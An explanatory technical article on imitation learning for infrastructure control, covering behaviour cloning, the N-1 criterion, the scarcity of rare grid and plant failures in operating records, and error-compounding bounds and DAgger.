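# Learning infrastructure control from expert demonstrations when dangerous contingencies are rare

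## What does it mean to learn infrastructure control from an expert?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In infrastructure, the program is a controller that receives the state of a power grid, process plant or road network and is trained to output the action the expert would take. The expert may be a person in a control room, or another program that finds good actions but takes too long to do so. The controller learns from demonstrations, each of which pairs a recorded situation with the action the expert took in it. A demonstration from a grid might pair the flows on every line at 14:05 with a dispatcher's order to lower one power station's output by 50 megawatts.

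Most demonstrations come from ordinary operation because equipment failures are rare. But a wrong action does the most damage during a failure. A controller can therefore match its expert very closely on average without anyone knowing how it would behave when equipment fails.

### The training objective and its rivals

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, describe as plain supervised learning: a model fits a function from situations to expert actions, much as another model might fit a function from photographs to labels. Let s be a situation, a the expert's action in it, and f(s, θ) the controller's output, where θ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters (usually the weights of a neural network). A loss function ℓ scores how far the output lies from the expert's action. The ideal,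 as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out, is the θ with the smallest expected loss over the situations the expert meets. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the average over the M recorded pairs stands in for it:

θ* ≈ arg min_θ (1/M) Σ_j ℓ(a_j, f(s_j, θ)), with j running from 1 to M

The chosen parameters minimize the controller's average disagreement with the expert across the record. For a continuous action, such as a valve opening, ℓ is commonly the squared distance between the controller's setting and the expert's. For a choice from a list, such as which breaker to open, the controller gives each option a probability, and ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

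The formula has no term for harm, so choosing the wrong breaker counts the same whether it slightly warms a cable or causes a blackout. Because the formula is an average, a type of situation that makes up one pair in ten thousand gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, and a situation missing from the record gets none.

Reinforcement learning starts from a stated reward instead. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, collects a reward r at each step, and adjusts itself to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) over time, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, the controller can learn to recover from them. It can also find actions that no expert tried. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) see a chance of finding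 cheap ways to relieve a grid that human operators currently overlook. Unlike behaviour cloning, which needs only the record of expert demonstrations, reinforcement learning requires somebody to write down the reward and build a simulator good enough to learn in, since no utility will let a controller cause blackouts while it learns.

Instead of learning a controller, engineers can solve an optimisation problem online. The program uses a mathematical model of the system to compute the best action that respects all limits in the current situation. Model predictive control, or MPC, repeatedly plans over a short future horizon, applies the first step, and plans again. An optimiser can handle a fault that has never happened before, provided that its model covers the fault and it finds an answer in time. Finding an answer in time is difficult for grids. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the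 problem becomes NP-hard once it includes every way of switching equipment. In practice, this means that the running time of exact methods can increase very rapidly as the grid grows. Many published methods therefore consider only a few substations or use a linear approximation that leaves out voltage.

### What there is to control

Operators of a high-voltage transmission grid keep the flow on each line below the level at which the line overheats, hold voltage in a safe range, and balance generation against consumption. They cannot send power down a chosen line, because physical laws determine how it divides among the lines. They can change how much power stations produce, which costs money, or how lines connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. They make these decisions over minutes, and Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, advances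 in five-minute steps. Protective relays automatically disconnect a faulted line within a fraction of a second.

In a process plant, such as a refinery or a waterworks, valves, pumps and heaters are used to control temperatures, pressures, levels and compositions. Simple feedback loops adjust this equipment every second or so, and operators or an MPC layer change the loops' targets over minutes or hours. A separate safety system with its own sensors shuts the unit down when a reading passes a hard limit, and excess pressure opens the relief valves directly.

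Traffic controllers set the length of green phases and the timing between neighbouring junctions. On motorways, they also set speed limits and the rate at which ramps admit cars. Signals change every few seconds, while timing plans may run for hours. At many junctions, a monitor switches the signals to flashing if two conflicting directions get green at the same time, but no similar device stops a queue from growing back through the next junction.

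These protections limit the direct harm a bad command can do, but they do not keep the service running. In a grid, they can also spread the problem, because a relay that disconnects a line to protect it shifts that line's load onto others.

### Contingencies and the N-1 criterion

A contingency is an unplanned loss or fault of equipment, such as a line outage, a stuck valve, or a blocked road. Grid operators plan for contingencies with the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid of N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them.

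Suppose three identical parallel lines feed a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. The city draws 240, so each line carries 80 and none is overloaded. If one line fails, the other two must carry 120 each. If protective equipment then disconnects one of those, the last line must carry all 240, and the city loses power. The grid was within its limits before the fault, but it was not N-1 secure, because it could not lose a line without overloading the others. It would have been N-1 secure if the city had drawn 200 megawatts or less, because two lines can carry that much.

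An operator who sees 240 megawatts on those lines has to act before anything breaks, perhaps by asking a power station inside the city to produce 40 more. This is a remedial action, a step to remove or prevent a violation of the grid's limits. Because good operators usually stay out of trouble, the log contains many demonstrations of how to avoid it but few of how to recover from it.

N-1 also protects against only one failure. Even with a total flow of 180 megawatts, a second failure would put all 180 on a single line. Engineers write N-k for the loss of k components, and the number of cases grows quickly with k. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs.

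### Human experts and software experts

Textbooks tend to treat the expert as a single abstraction. Santana calls it an oracle, which returns the correct action for any state and can be either a human operator or a scripted controller. In infrastructure, the difference between the two matters a great deal.

The learner usually works from a log of a human expert's decisions, such as the archived decisions of RTE's dispatchers, and cannot ask about situations the log doesn't cover. If no storm ever took out two particular lines together while a third was down for maintenance, the log contains no action for that state, and more careful training will not produce one. Researchers could question the operators using a simulator, but Zare and colleagues report that frequent queries tire people out, and that their answers then come late or wrong. This makes DAgger, a method in which the expert labels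 the situations that the learner's own actions lead to, far more limited when the expert is a person than when it is a program.

A software expert is a program that researchers can query for any simulated state, such as an optimiser, a search through simulated futures or a set of rules. They can remove any power line at any hour of a simulated year and record the program's response, thousands of times overnight. The supply of emergencies is then limited mainly by computing time and by whether researchers think of the right ones to simulate. But the program's answers are only as good as its objective and its model of the system, and a learner that copies the answers will copy their errors too. These include errors about how equipment behaves under extreme stress, where engineers have little data to check a model against.

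The safety implications of imitating an expert differ depending on whether the expert is a person or a piece of software. A controller trained on logs of human operators learns from real judgement, but the logs contain few or no disasters. With a software expert, the builders can include as many disasters as they choose to simulate, but the controller learns from no real ones.

### Why copy at all?

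When the expert is a program that can already choose control actions, the reason to train a network to imitate it is speed. An optimiser may need minutes to make a decision that the operator needs now, whereas a trained network needs only one forward pass. The expert's slow computation is confined to training.

The main reason to learn from a human expert is to capture knowledge that nobody has managed to write down. Hirota's *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan* (1994) gives an example from water purification. Experts could run the process even though the result of a chemical dose shows only after a few hours and no reasonable set of equations fitted the process. A newcomer usually needed more than five years to become an expert operator. According to van der Sar and colleagues, grid operators also often rely on experience to solve problems in real time, because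 simulation takes a lot of computation. Their decisions also contain trade-offs that are hard to state as a reward, such as how much money to spend today to guard against a small chance of a blackout.

Another plausible reason to learn from experts is that staff may accept the resulting controller more readily. Operators can judge a familiar move faster than a strange one, and may be more willing to trust a controller that acts like a colleague. This familiarity is a disadvantage in an emergency, though, when a move that looks familiar may be exactly wrong.

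How much this matters depends on whether the controller advises an operator or acts directly. In an advisory role, it proposes an action and the operator decides, which tends to stop small errors. In closed-loop control, its output goes straight to the equipment and the result becomes its next input, so errors can carry into later decisions. Advice is safer for most of the year. But in a fast-moving fault, the operator has little time to check a proposal and little experience of the situation to check it against, so human review is probably weakest when the controller is least reliable.

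### From fuzzy rules to neural networks

The idea of extracting a controller from an operator's behaviour predates the current terms for it. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers from fuzzy rules, if-then statements over graded terms such as "slightly too hot". Most of the rules came from interviews and operating manuals. Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, lists the operator's control actions as another source, from which an engineer can deduce rules that the operator may be using unknowingly.

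Lee credits Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno with an algorithm for learning control rules from an operator's actions, and dates their paper, *Derivation of Fuzzy Control Rules from Human Operator's Control Actions*, to 1983. Each rule pairs a fuzzy condition, such as "temperature high and pressure low", with a formula f, often a linear one, that computes the control action from the measurements. The engineer watches or asks the operator to find out which measurements they look at, then uses least-squares regression to fit the parameters of f to the recorded actions. Apart from the fuzzy terms, this is behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss. *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (Takagi and Sugeno, 1985) presents a method for identifying a system from its input and output data, with a water-cleaning process and a steelmaking converter as the industrial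 cases.

Fuzzy controllers were used on real infrastructure, but the early ones mostly followed rules that engineers had written from operators' know-how. In the water-treatment project that Hirota describes, ten rules were enough to reproduce the expert's operation in a trial in Akita. Hitachi's fuzzy train controller went into service on the Sendai subway in July 1987, nearly eight years after work began. Hirota attributes part of the delay to officials who wanted to be sure the new technique was safe.

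Neural networks came next. The first version of ALVINN, a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, learned from a software expert, although ALVINN is well known for learning from a human driver. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained this version on 1,200 simulated road images. The software expert used geometry to calculate the correct answer for each image, which was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated images, the network's answer was within two steps of the correct one, on a scale of 45 steering directions, about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second.

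A year later, Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn to steer in under five minutes by watching a person drive. Earlier training in simulation had sometimes failed. For instance, a network trained on gently curved artificial roads failed when the real road turned sharply.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes two problems with training a network on real driving. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to return there after straying. It would still stray, and then meet situations absent from its training, a mismatch now known as covariate shift. Long straight stretches also harmed training, because hundreds of near-identical images could overwrite what the network had learned about bends. Pomerleau's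 remedy was to shift each camera image sideways in software, creating 14 extra views in which the van appeared off-centre, and to calculate the steering correction for each.

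## How many dangerous situations do operating records contain?

In 2017, researchers at RTE and several French laboratories tried to train a program on the decisions of real grid dispatchers. RTE had archived the state of the French high-voltage grid every five minutes since November 2011, producing about 485,000 snapshots by August 2016. Each snapshot covers more than 11,000 lines, the power entering and leaving the grid at every point, and the connections between pieces of equipment. But nobody had recorded why dispatchers switched equipment, as Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*.

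A dispatcher may open a breaker to relieve an overloaded line, to let a crew work on the line, or to check that the breaker still opens. All three look the same in the snapshots, where a connection present at 10:00 is gone by 10:05. A controller trained on every change would learn the maintenance schedule along with the responses to danger. The team had based its approach on AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that first learned the board game Go by imitating expert players. Go records don't have this problem, because an expert makes every move to win.

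The team still wanted to learn from people. Dispatchers know, for instance, which breakers are in bad shape, and a program that copied the dispatchers would avoid those breakers too.

### Recovering remedial actions from snapshots

Donnot and colleagues looked for the switching that had protected the grid by simulating what would have happened without it. Their first algorithm keeps the grid's connections from time t, applies the production and consumption recorded at a later time, t + h, and computes the flows. If a line overloads in this simulated grid, one of the changes dispatchers made between t and t + h may have prevented the overload. The second algorithm lists those changes, tries subsets of them on the simulated grid, and keeps the smallest subsets that remove the overload.

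Suppose that between 16:00 and 19:00 dispatchers split a substation in two, tested a breaker elsewhere and disconnected a distant line for painting. If the connections had stayed as they were at 16:00, the 19:00 demand would have loaded one line to 104% of its limit. Adding the breaker test or the disconnection doesn't change that overload, but splitting the substation brings the line down to 88%. The overloaded grid, paired with the split, then becomes one demonstration.

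The full search was too slow, so the team simplified it. They compared each snapshot with 26 later times, from five minutes to 24 hours ahead. They tried only one change at a time, since dispatchers rarely need to act at several substations at once. And they counted a grid as safe if every line carried less than 95% of its thermal limit, the level above which it overheats. The first six months of 2012 gave these results:

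| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| What-if grids simulated | 1,163,940 |
| Unsafe grids | 81,476 |
| Unsafe grids that a single change made safe | 17,587 |
| Different remedial actions | 3,266 |
| Lines stressed in at least one grid | 2,008 |
| Stressed lines with at least one remedial action | 964 |

About 7% of the simulated grids were unsafe, and the search found a single remedial action for about a fifth of those. The 81,476 unsafe grids overstate how often the French grid was in danger during the half year, because many pairs of earlier and later snapshots fall on either side of the same switching action. One difficult evening can therefore appear dozens of times. The 17,587 usable cases contain only 3,266 different actions, even though the team counted an action twice if it relieved two different lines. For 1,044 of the stressed lines, more than half, the search found no action to copy.

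Some of the unsafe grids are also artificial. When the researchers applied peak-hour demand to connections chosen for the quietest hour, the simulator often could not find a solution. The method also can't recover the intention behind an action. If a crew disconnected a line for painting and this happened to relieve a neighbouring line, the search would label the disconnection as a remedial action.

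The simplified safety test probably matters more than any of this, because it leaves out the N-1 criterion. Including it would have taken about 10,000 times more computation, since the simulator would have had to remove every line in turn from every grid. The earlier example of a city on three lines, each loaded to 80% of its limit, passes the 95% test but is not N-1 secure. If a dispatcher had switched something to fix that weakness, the search would have missed it.

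When it published, the team had not yet trained a controller on the recovered actions. It had trained a neural network to predict power flows, partly to make an N-1 version of the search computationally feasible. On a test grid with 118 connection points, the neural network's predictions were off by one or two per cent, and it ran about 450 times faster than the simulator.

Lerousseau (2021), in *Design and implementation of an environment*, a report from a 2018 internship on the same programme of work, explains that the researchers lacked labelled examples of crises and the dispatchers' responses to them. The actions recovered a year earlier had evidently not solved this problem. The researchers turned instead to reinforcement learning in a simulator and planned a public competition around it.

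Operating records may not even show exactly how the grid was connected. In *LEAP nets for power grid perturbations* (2019), Donnot, Donon and colleagues trained a neural network to predict flows using RTE's data for the Toulouse area from 2012 to 2017. They report that the data showed which lines were out of service but not exactly how the substations were connected. This seems to conflict with the 2017 study, which treated those connections as known for the whole country. The 2019 paper also reports that data are plentiful for the grid's normal connections, sparse for any single change, and extremely scarce or absent for two changes at once.

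### Why the record is so thin

Dangerous situations are rare in the records mainly because operators prevent them. According to Lerousseau, RTE's dispatchers usually simulate the loss of single elements and act before anything has failed, so most of their logged actions concern healthy grids. A dispatcher might split a substation at 15:00 because the forecast for 18:00 shows that losing one line would overload another. The 15:00 snapshot shows no reason for the action, so a program learning from it would also need the forecasts and production plans the dispatcher used. Lerousseau gives this as a second obstacle to learning from the archive, besides the missing labels.

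When something fails, automatic protection usually acts first. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western North American grid, lists 1,223 protection system operations for the last quarter of 2025 in its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). A relay can disconnect a line, and so change the grid, well before the next five-minute snapshot. The log then shows how people dealt with the aftermath, but the overload itself may never appear.

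Operators also have personal styles of decision-making, as Marot, Rozier and colleagues, all at RTE, write in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2022). Some run many simulations before they act, and others rely on experience. These differences do little harm to data from ordinary days, because thousands of examples show what is typical. But if a fault has happened only twice and two operators handled it differently, a program cannot determine which response was better, or whether both were fine.

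Collecting data for longer is of limited help because old records can become outdated. Marot and colleagues point out that renewable power is changing the patterns on the grid, even within a year, so familiar solutions may stop working. A response to a storm in 2012 may be wrong for the grid of 2026. They want software that stores each problem as a task, along with its context and the decision taken. This would solve the labelling problem for future decisions, but it would not provide more emergencies to learn from. Pooling data between companies could, but Marot and colleagues note that confidentiality often prevents operators from sharing real decisions.

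### How often serious failures happen

Small failures are common. In 2025, unplanned faults kept 9.2% of North America's conventional generating capacity out of service, according to Utility Dive, which cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Past rates rarely exceeded 8%. Dispatchers therefore get a lot of practice at running a grid with a power station missing, and their logs should contain many examples of it.

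WECC sorts disturbances into categories of rising severity, and those in Category 2 or above typically occur less than once a year across the whole western grid. The last quarter of 2025 was exceptional, with nine categorised events, including one in Category 3 that involved the loss of lines, generation and customers' supply. The same quarter had 14 events with at least three simultaneous outages, more than planners usually consider. Two of the 14 involved 18 outages each, apparently more than in any other event of the past decade, and all of those outages lasted less than 17 minutes.

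RTE archives 105,120 snapshots a year, and a 17-minute event covers three or four of them. If one severe event of that length happened each year, fewer than twenty snapshots in an archive of 485,000 would show one. These would probably come from four or five unrelated events, so a log of several years can easily miss a given type of contingency.

An emergency can also pass without the action that a learned controller most needs examples of, such as load shedding, where operators deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. NERC reported in June 2025 that 30 weather events in the United States and Canada had each caused more than a billion dollars in losses in 2024, and that operators had not shed load in any of them. Those events therefore added no demonstrations of load shedding to the operating records.

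The worst events may have no precedent. Agence Europe's *Blackout on Iberian peninsula* reports that ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, described the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 as the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. A controller trained on European operating records from before that day would have had no examples of people handling such an event.

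These figures cover only power grids. Drivers encounter blocked lanes far more often than grid dispatchers encounter blackouts, but blockages differ in place, time and traffic, so there may still be few examples of any one combination. Process plants log manual interventions in databases, but hardly anyone analyses them, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) in *Managing the unexpected*. Plants usually rely on people to recover from safety alarms, because an alarm can have too many possible causes to automate the response.

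### Many people, one fault

A training simulator can put many people through the same emergency, which a working plant can't. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, and analysed the results of 87. Each ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a technician out in the plant could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes until help arrived.

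The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first had no special support, and the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the same filter and read its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had the filter, the on-screen procedures and advice from an AI program. They then fitted two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, to the results to estimate the chance of success.

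Nearly everyone managed the easiest fault, with estimates between 0.94 and 0.99. For the failed nitrogen supply the estimates ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. The hardest fault defeated most people:

| Support during the hardest fault | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
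| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The two models give different results for which kind of support worked best, so the study is only weak evidence on that question. The AI advice clearly sped up reactions and recovery in the two easier faults, but it made no significant difference to the error rate in the hardest one. In both models, most people failed at the hardest fault. Multiplying the estimates by the group sizes gives between 31 and 34 successes in 87 attempts.

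Imitation learning therefore also faces a shortage of successful responses to copy. Behaviour cloning treats the recorded action as correct, but in the hardest fault more than half of the records end in failure. Discarding the failures, as researchers also do with some simulated grid data, would leave about a third of an already small set. Professional operators would presumably do better than students, but they also seldom meet such faults, so their success rate would very likely fall at least somewhat.

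The simulator's logs are much more detailed than RTE's snapshots. They record when an operator switched a valve from automatic to manual, each later adjustment, every alarm acknowledged or silenced and every display opened, alongside the plant's temperatures and pressures. They also record how the episode ended, and the researchers know exactly which fault they caused. The logs don't record what the operator was thinking. Amazu and colleagues asked about this separately in questionnaires, and the volunteers' ratings of how well they had understood the situation strongly predicted success. Two people may press the same button, one because they have found the cause and the other as a guess, and a controller that learns from the log would treat them alike.

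Simulator sessions with people are also slow to collect. Holding the reactor for 18 minutes, 87 times, takes about 26 hours and yields data on only one fault in one plant.

### Where recent projects get their data

Prominent recent projects on AI for grid control rooms use optimisation or simulation instead of dispatchers' logs. The Dutch operator TenneT has put GridOptions, which finds its suggestions by optimisation, into its control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool at any transmission operator. In Denmark, the operator Energinet and IBM are developing a "virtual operator" to warn staff of possible N-1 violations. Its training material is 400 terabytes of simulation data, according to *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025).

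Logs at other companies may be even less useful than RTE's for learning topology actions, because a controller that copied operators who rarely use these actions would rarely use them either. Lerousseau reports that splitting substations makes up most of the manual interventions at RTE, but *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes transmission operators' use of such actions in general as minimal. They are rarely used even though GridOptions has shown that even simple ones could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20%.

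TenneT's researchers have also tried imitation learning. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a neural network to copy two rule-based expert programs, one of which takes the N-1 criterion into account when choosing actions.

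## Why does accurate imitation on ordinary days not carry over to rare failures?

A controller can match nearly all of its expert's recorded decisions and still fail when a line trips. This can happen for four reasons. The fault may never have occurred during the recording period. It may be in the log, but so rarely that training gives it almost no weight. The controller's small mistakes may lead to situations the expert never encountered. And the expert may have acted on information, such as a storm warning, that the controller does not receive. DAgger, the best-known remedy, deals only with the controller's mistakes.

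### Faults missing from the record

Suppose a particular contingency has probability p of happening on any given day, independently of other days. The probability that N days of records contain no example of it is

(1 − p)^N

If a fault happens on one day in 2,000, or about once in five and a half years, a log of 1,000 days has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, since (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61.

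A real system can fail in many ways. If 200 different contingencies each have this probability, the log will on average contain no examples of about 121 of them, one example of about 61, and two or more of about 18. Yet one of the 200 happens every ten days on average, and one of the 121 missing from the log happens about every 17 days. A controller trained on nearly three years of data would therefore probably meet a fault it had never seen in its first month of operation.

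Longer logs help only slowly, because it would take about 29 years of records to bring the expected number of missing contingencies below one, and by then much of the equipment would have changed. Storms also cause faults in clusters, so for the same average rate, a log is more likely to contain no examples of a given fault than the formula predicts. The right response may also depend on the state of the system. If it differs between ten equally likely patterns of demand, each combination of fault and pattern has a probability of 1 in 20,000 per day, and the chance that the log lacks a given combination rises to 95%.

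A neural network may still act correctly in a failure that is missing from its training examples. The loss of one line may call for much the same response as the loss of its neighbour, and the network may learn the similarity. But we cannot confirm this from the log, because it has no example of that failure to check against.

### Rare examples in an average

Suppose the log does contain emergencies, which make up 100 of its 100,000 demonstrations (0.1%). A controller that copies every ordinary decision but gets every emergency wrong scores 99.9%. A second controller handles every emergency correctly but differs from the expert on 200 ordinary decisions, many of them perhaps harmless, and scores 99.8%. An engineer who chooses by accuracy will therefore choose the controller that fails in every emergency.

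The logarithmic loss has the same weakness. If the controller gives the right emergency action a probability of 0.01, each emergency has a loss of 4.6, which adds only 0.0046 to the average loss. Raising the probability of the right ordinary action from 0.985 to 0.99 lowers the average by about 0.005. This small improvement on ordinary decisions can therefore reduce the average loss slightly more than handling every emergency perfectly would.

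Engineers can give rare examples more weight, which often makes sense because the data for grid controllers contain few of them. But weighting one storm a hundredfold is like showing the controller that same storm a hundred times, and it adds no information about the next storm.

A related problem arises when the controller receives the expert's previous action as an input. Zare and colleagues describe how the controller can then do well by repeating that action, which researchers call the copycat problem. If a plant operator moves a valve at one step in 200, repeating the last setting agrees with the operator 99.5% of the time but is wrong each time the operator moves the valve in response to something.

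*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to brake if it was braking a moment ago. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues disagree with researchers who had blamed such failures on the learner confusing causes with correlations. They argue that the learner observes everything that matters in these cases, and that enough data from every kind of situation would correct the problem. They are probably right, but this helps little with rare failures, because the log doesn't cover every kind of situation.

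### How small errors compound

The braking car also shows that a controller's actions affect what it has to deal with next. A wrong switching action changes the grid, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and let each step cost between 0 (no harm) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the rate at which the controller disagrees with the expert in the situations that the expert meets. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound takes four steps to derive:

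1. Start the controller and the expert in the same situation, with the same demand, weather and faults. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same situation.
2. The chance that they disagree at least once during the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After the first disagreement, the controller may be somewhere the expert never went, so its accuracy on the expert's data says nothing about what it will do. At worst, it fails completely at every step, at an extra cost of T.
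4. Multiplying the chance of a disagreement by the worst cost gives

J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the possible extra cost.

A day of five-minute decisions has 288 steps. If the learned controller's choice differs from the expert's once per 10,000 decisions, the chance of any difference during the day is under 3%. The bound still allows the controller to do worse than the expert by the equivalent of 8.3 steps, or 41 minutes, of complete failure every day.

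Some systems come close to this worst case. If any mistake leads to a state from which the controller has not learned to recover, a mistake at step t adds about T − t to the total loss. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of roughly T²ε/2.

More data from the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person demonstrate how to steer a kart around a floating track in the video game Super Tux Kart. A controller trained on these laps by behaviour cloning kept falling off the track, and adding more laps did not improve it. The laps were all very similar, and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

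### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing recoveries. It works as follows:

1. The expert runs the system, and a first controller learns from the recorded situations and actions.
2. That controller runs the system, while the researchers record the situations it gets into, including those its own mistakes cause.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
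4. The researchers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new controller on the whole collection.
5. They repeat the process from step 2 and finally keep the controller that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor first controller may lead the system into situations that never arise under later controllers.

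To see why the bound becomes linear, imagine that the controller makes the first t decisions of a run and the expert makes the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's run, and with t = T it is the controller's. Each increase of t by one hands a single extra decision to the controller, in a situation that the controller itself has reached. Let ε now be the average rate of disagreement in those situations. Because the expert takes over straight after the extra decision, a mistake costs only as much as an expert cannot repair. If u is the most that one mistake can cost in this way, adding up the T handovers gives

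J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With u = 3 and the same error rate as before, the bound for a day falls from 8.3 to about 0.09.

Collecting labels in the controller's own situations makes this new ε small. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained controllers has an error rate in its own situations close to the best that its type of model could achieve on the collected data. The proof requires a convex loss function, which neural networks generally do not have, so the result is a useful guide for them but does not guarantee this error rate.

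In the kart game, the DAgger controller never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training with about 1,000 data points each. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of each move. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck right up against obstacles, but it learned to get free after training with DAgger.

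The linear bound is only useful if u is small. In a grid with spare capacity, a dispatcher can usually reverse a poor switching action a few minutes later. But if the action sets off a cascade of line trips, even the best dispatcher may need the rest of the day to restore supply. Then u is close to T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one. DAgger's guarantee is therefore likely to be weakest just after a contingency, when the grid has little margin left.

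### Drift and new faults

DAgger corrects drift that the learner's own mistakes cause, such as a kart straying from the middle of the track. It does not produce natural faults that have not yet happened, such as a lightning strike on a power line, because the controller's actions do not affect whether they occur.

Suppose engineers run DAgger for 20 rounds of 50 simulated days each, with faults occurring at their natural rate. Over those 1,000 days, each contingency from the earlier example again has a 61% chance of never appearing. If the simulator generates no faults, the chance is 100%. These figures don't apply to faults that the controller causes itself, for example by overloading a line until it trips. Engineers have to add other faults to the simulator deliberately and have an expert respond to them, which is practical mainly when the expert is a program.

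*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a mathematical example of this limit. One situation in the example would reveal at once which rule the expert follows, but the expert never enters it. DAgger gains nothing from this situation because it does not deliberately steer towards it, whereas a method that does can copy the expert perfectly after a few runs. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but deliberately tripping a line in a simulator follows the same idea.

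The distinction also appears in attempts to prevent drift without new data. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) trains robots so that small deviations shrink and the robot returns to movements the expert demonstrated. Its analysis separates the robot's state from that of its environment, such as the speed of an air-hockey puck. If the robot has no model of the environment, the limit on its drift holds only while the environment stays within a fixed distance of what it was in training. A major fault breaks that assumption, and a stuck valve also breaks the assumption that the designers know how the controlled equipment responds to commands.

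### Three regimes of covariate shift

Behaviour cloning often works well in practice despite the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing problems into three regimes, according to whether the model can represent the expert exactly and whether the expert visits the situations that the learner will reach:

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's situations? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning | Remedy |
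|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε | New answers from the expert |

C is the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert did. If the learner spends 2% of its time with a nearly overloaded line and the expert spent 0.1%, C is at least 20. If the expert was never in that situation, C is infinite.

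In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues run the learner in a simulator to find which situations it reaches, then give more weight to the existing demonstrations from those situations. If the estimated weights are accurate, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T. This is attractive for human logs because the operators don't have to be questioned again.

However, the classification assumes unlimited data, which would include every contingency that can happen. In the earlier example, 121 of the 200 contingencies are still missing from the log after 1,000 days, and no weighting can make up for having zero examples. Ordinary grid or plant operation may well fall in the easy or Goldilocks regime, but for those 121 faults the learner is in much the same position as in the hard regime.

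Spencer and colleagues concluded that common simulated control tasks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers meet in real systems, so good results on them do not show that imitation will avoid those errors. Behaviour cloning from 25 expert runs nearly matched the expert on most of the common tasks. On one with a walking robot, it scored 5,349, against 5,496 for the expert.

### When behaviour cloning avoids the penalty

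Foster and colleagues went further and proved that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty even without the expert's help during training. Their main result needs four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss.
- The expert's rule is among the K candidate controllers that the model can represent.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The controller uses the same parameters at every step, so each run provides many examples for fitting them.

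Let n be the number of recorded runs and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2K/δ) / n

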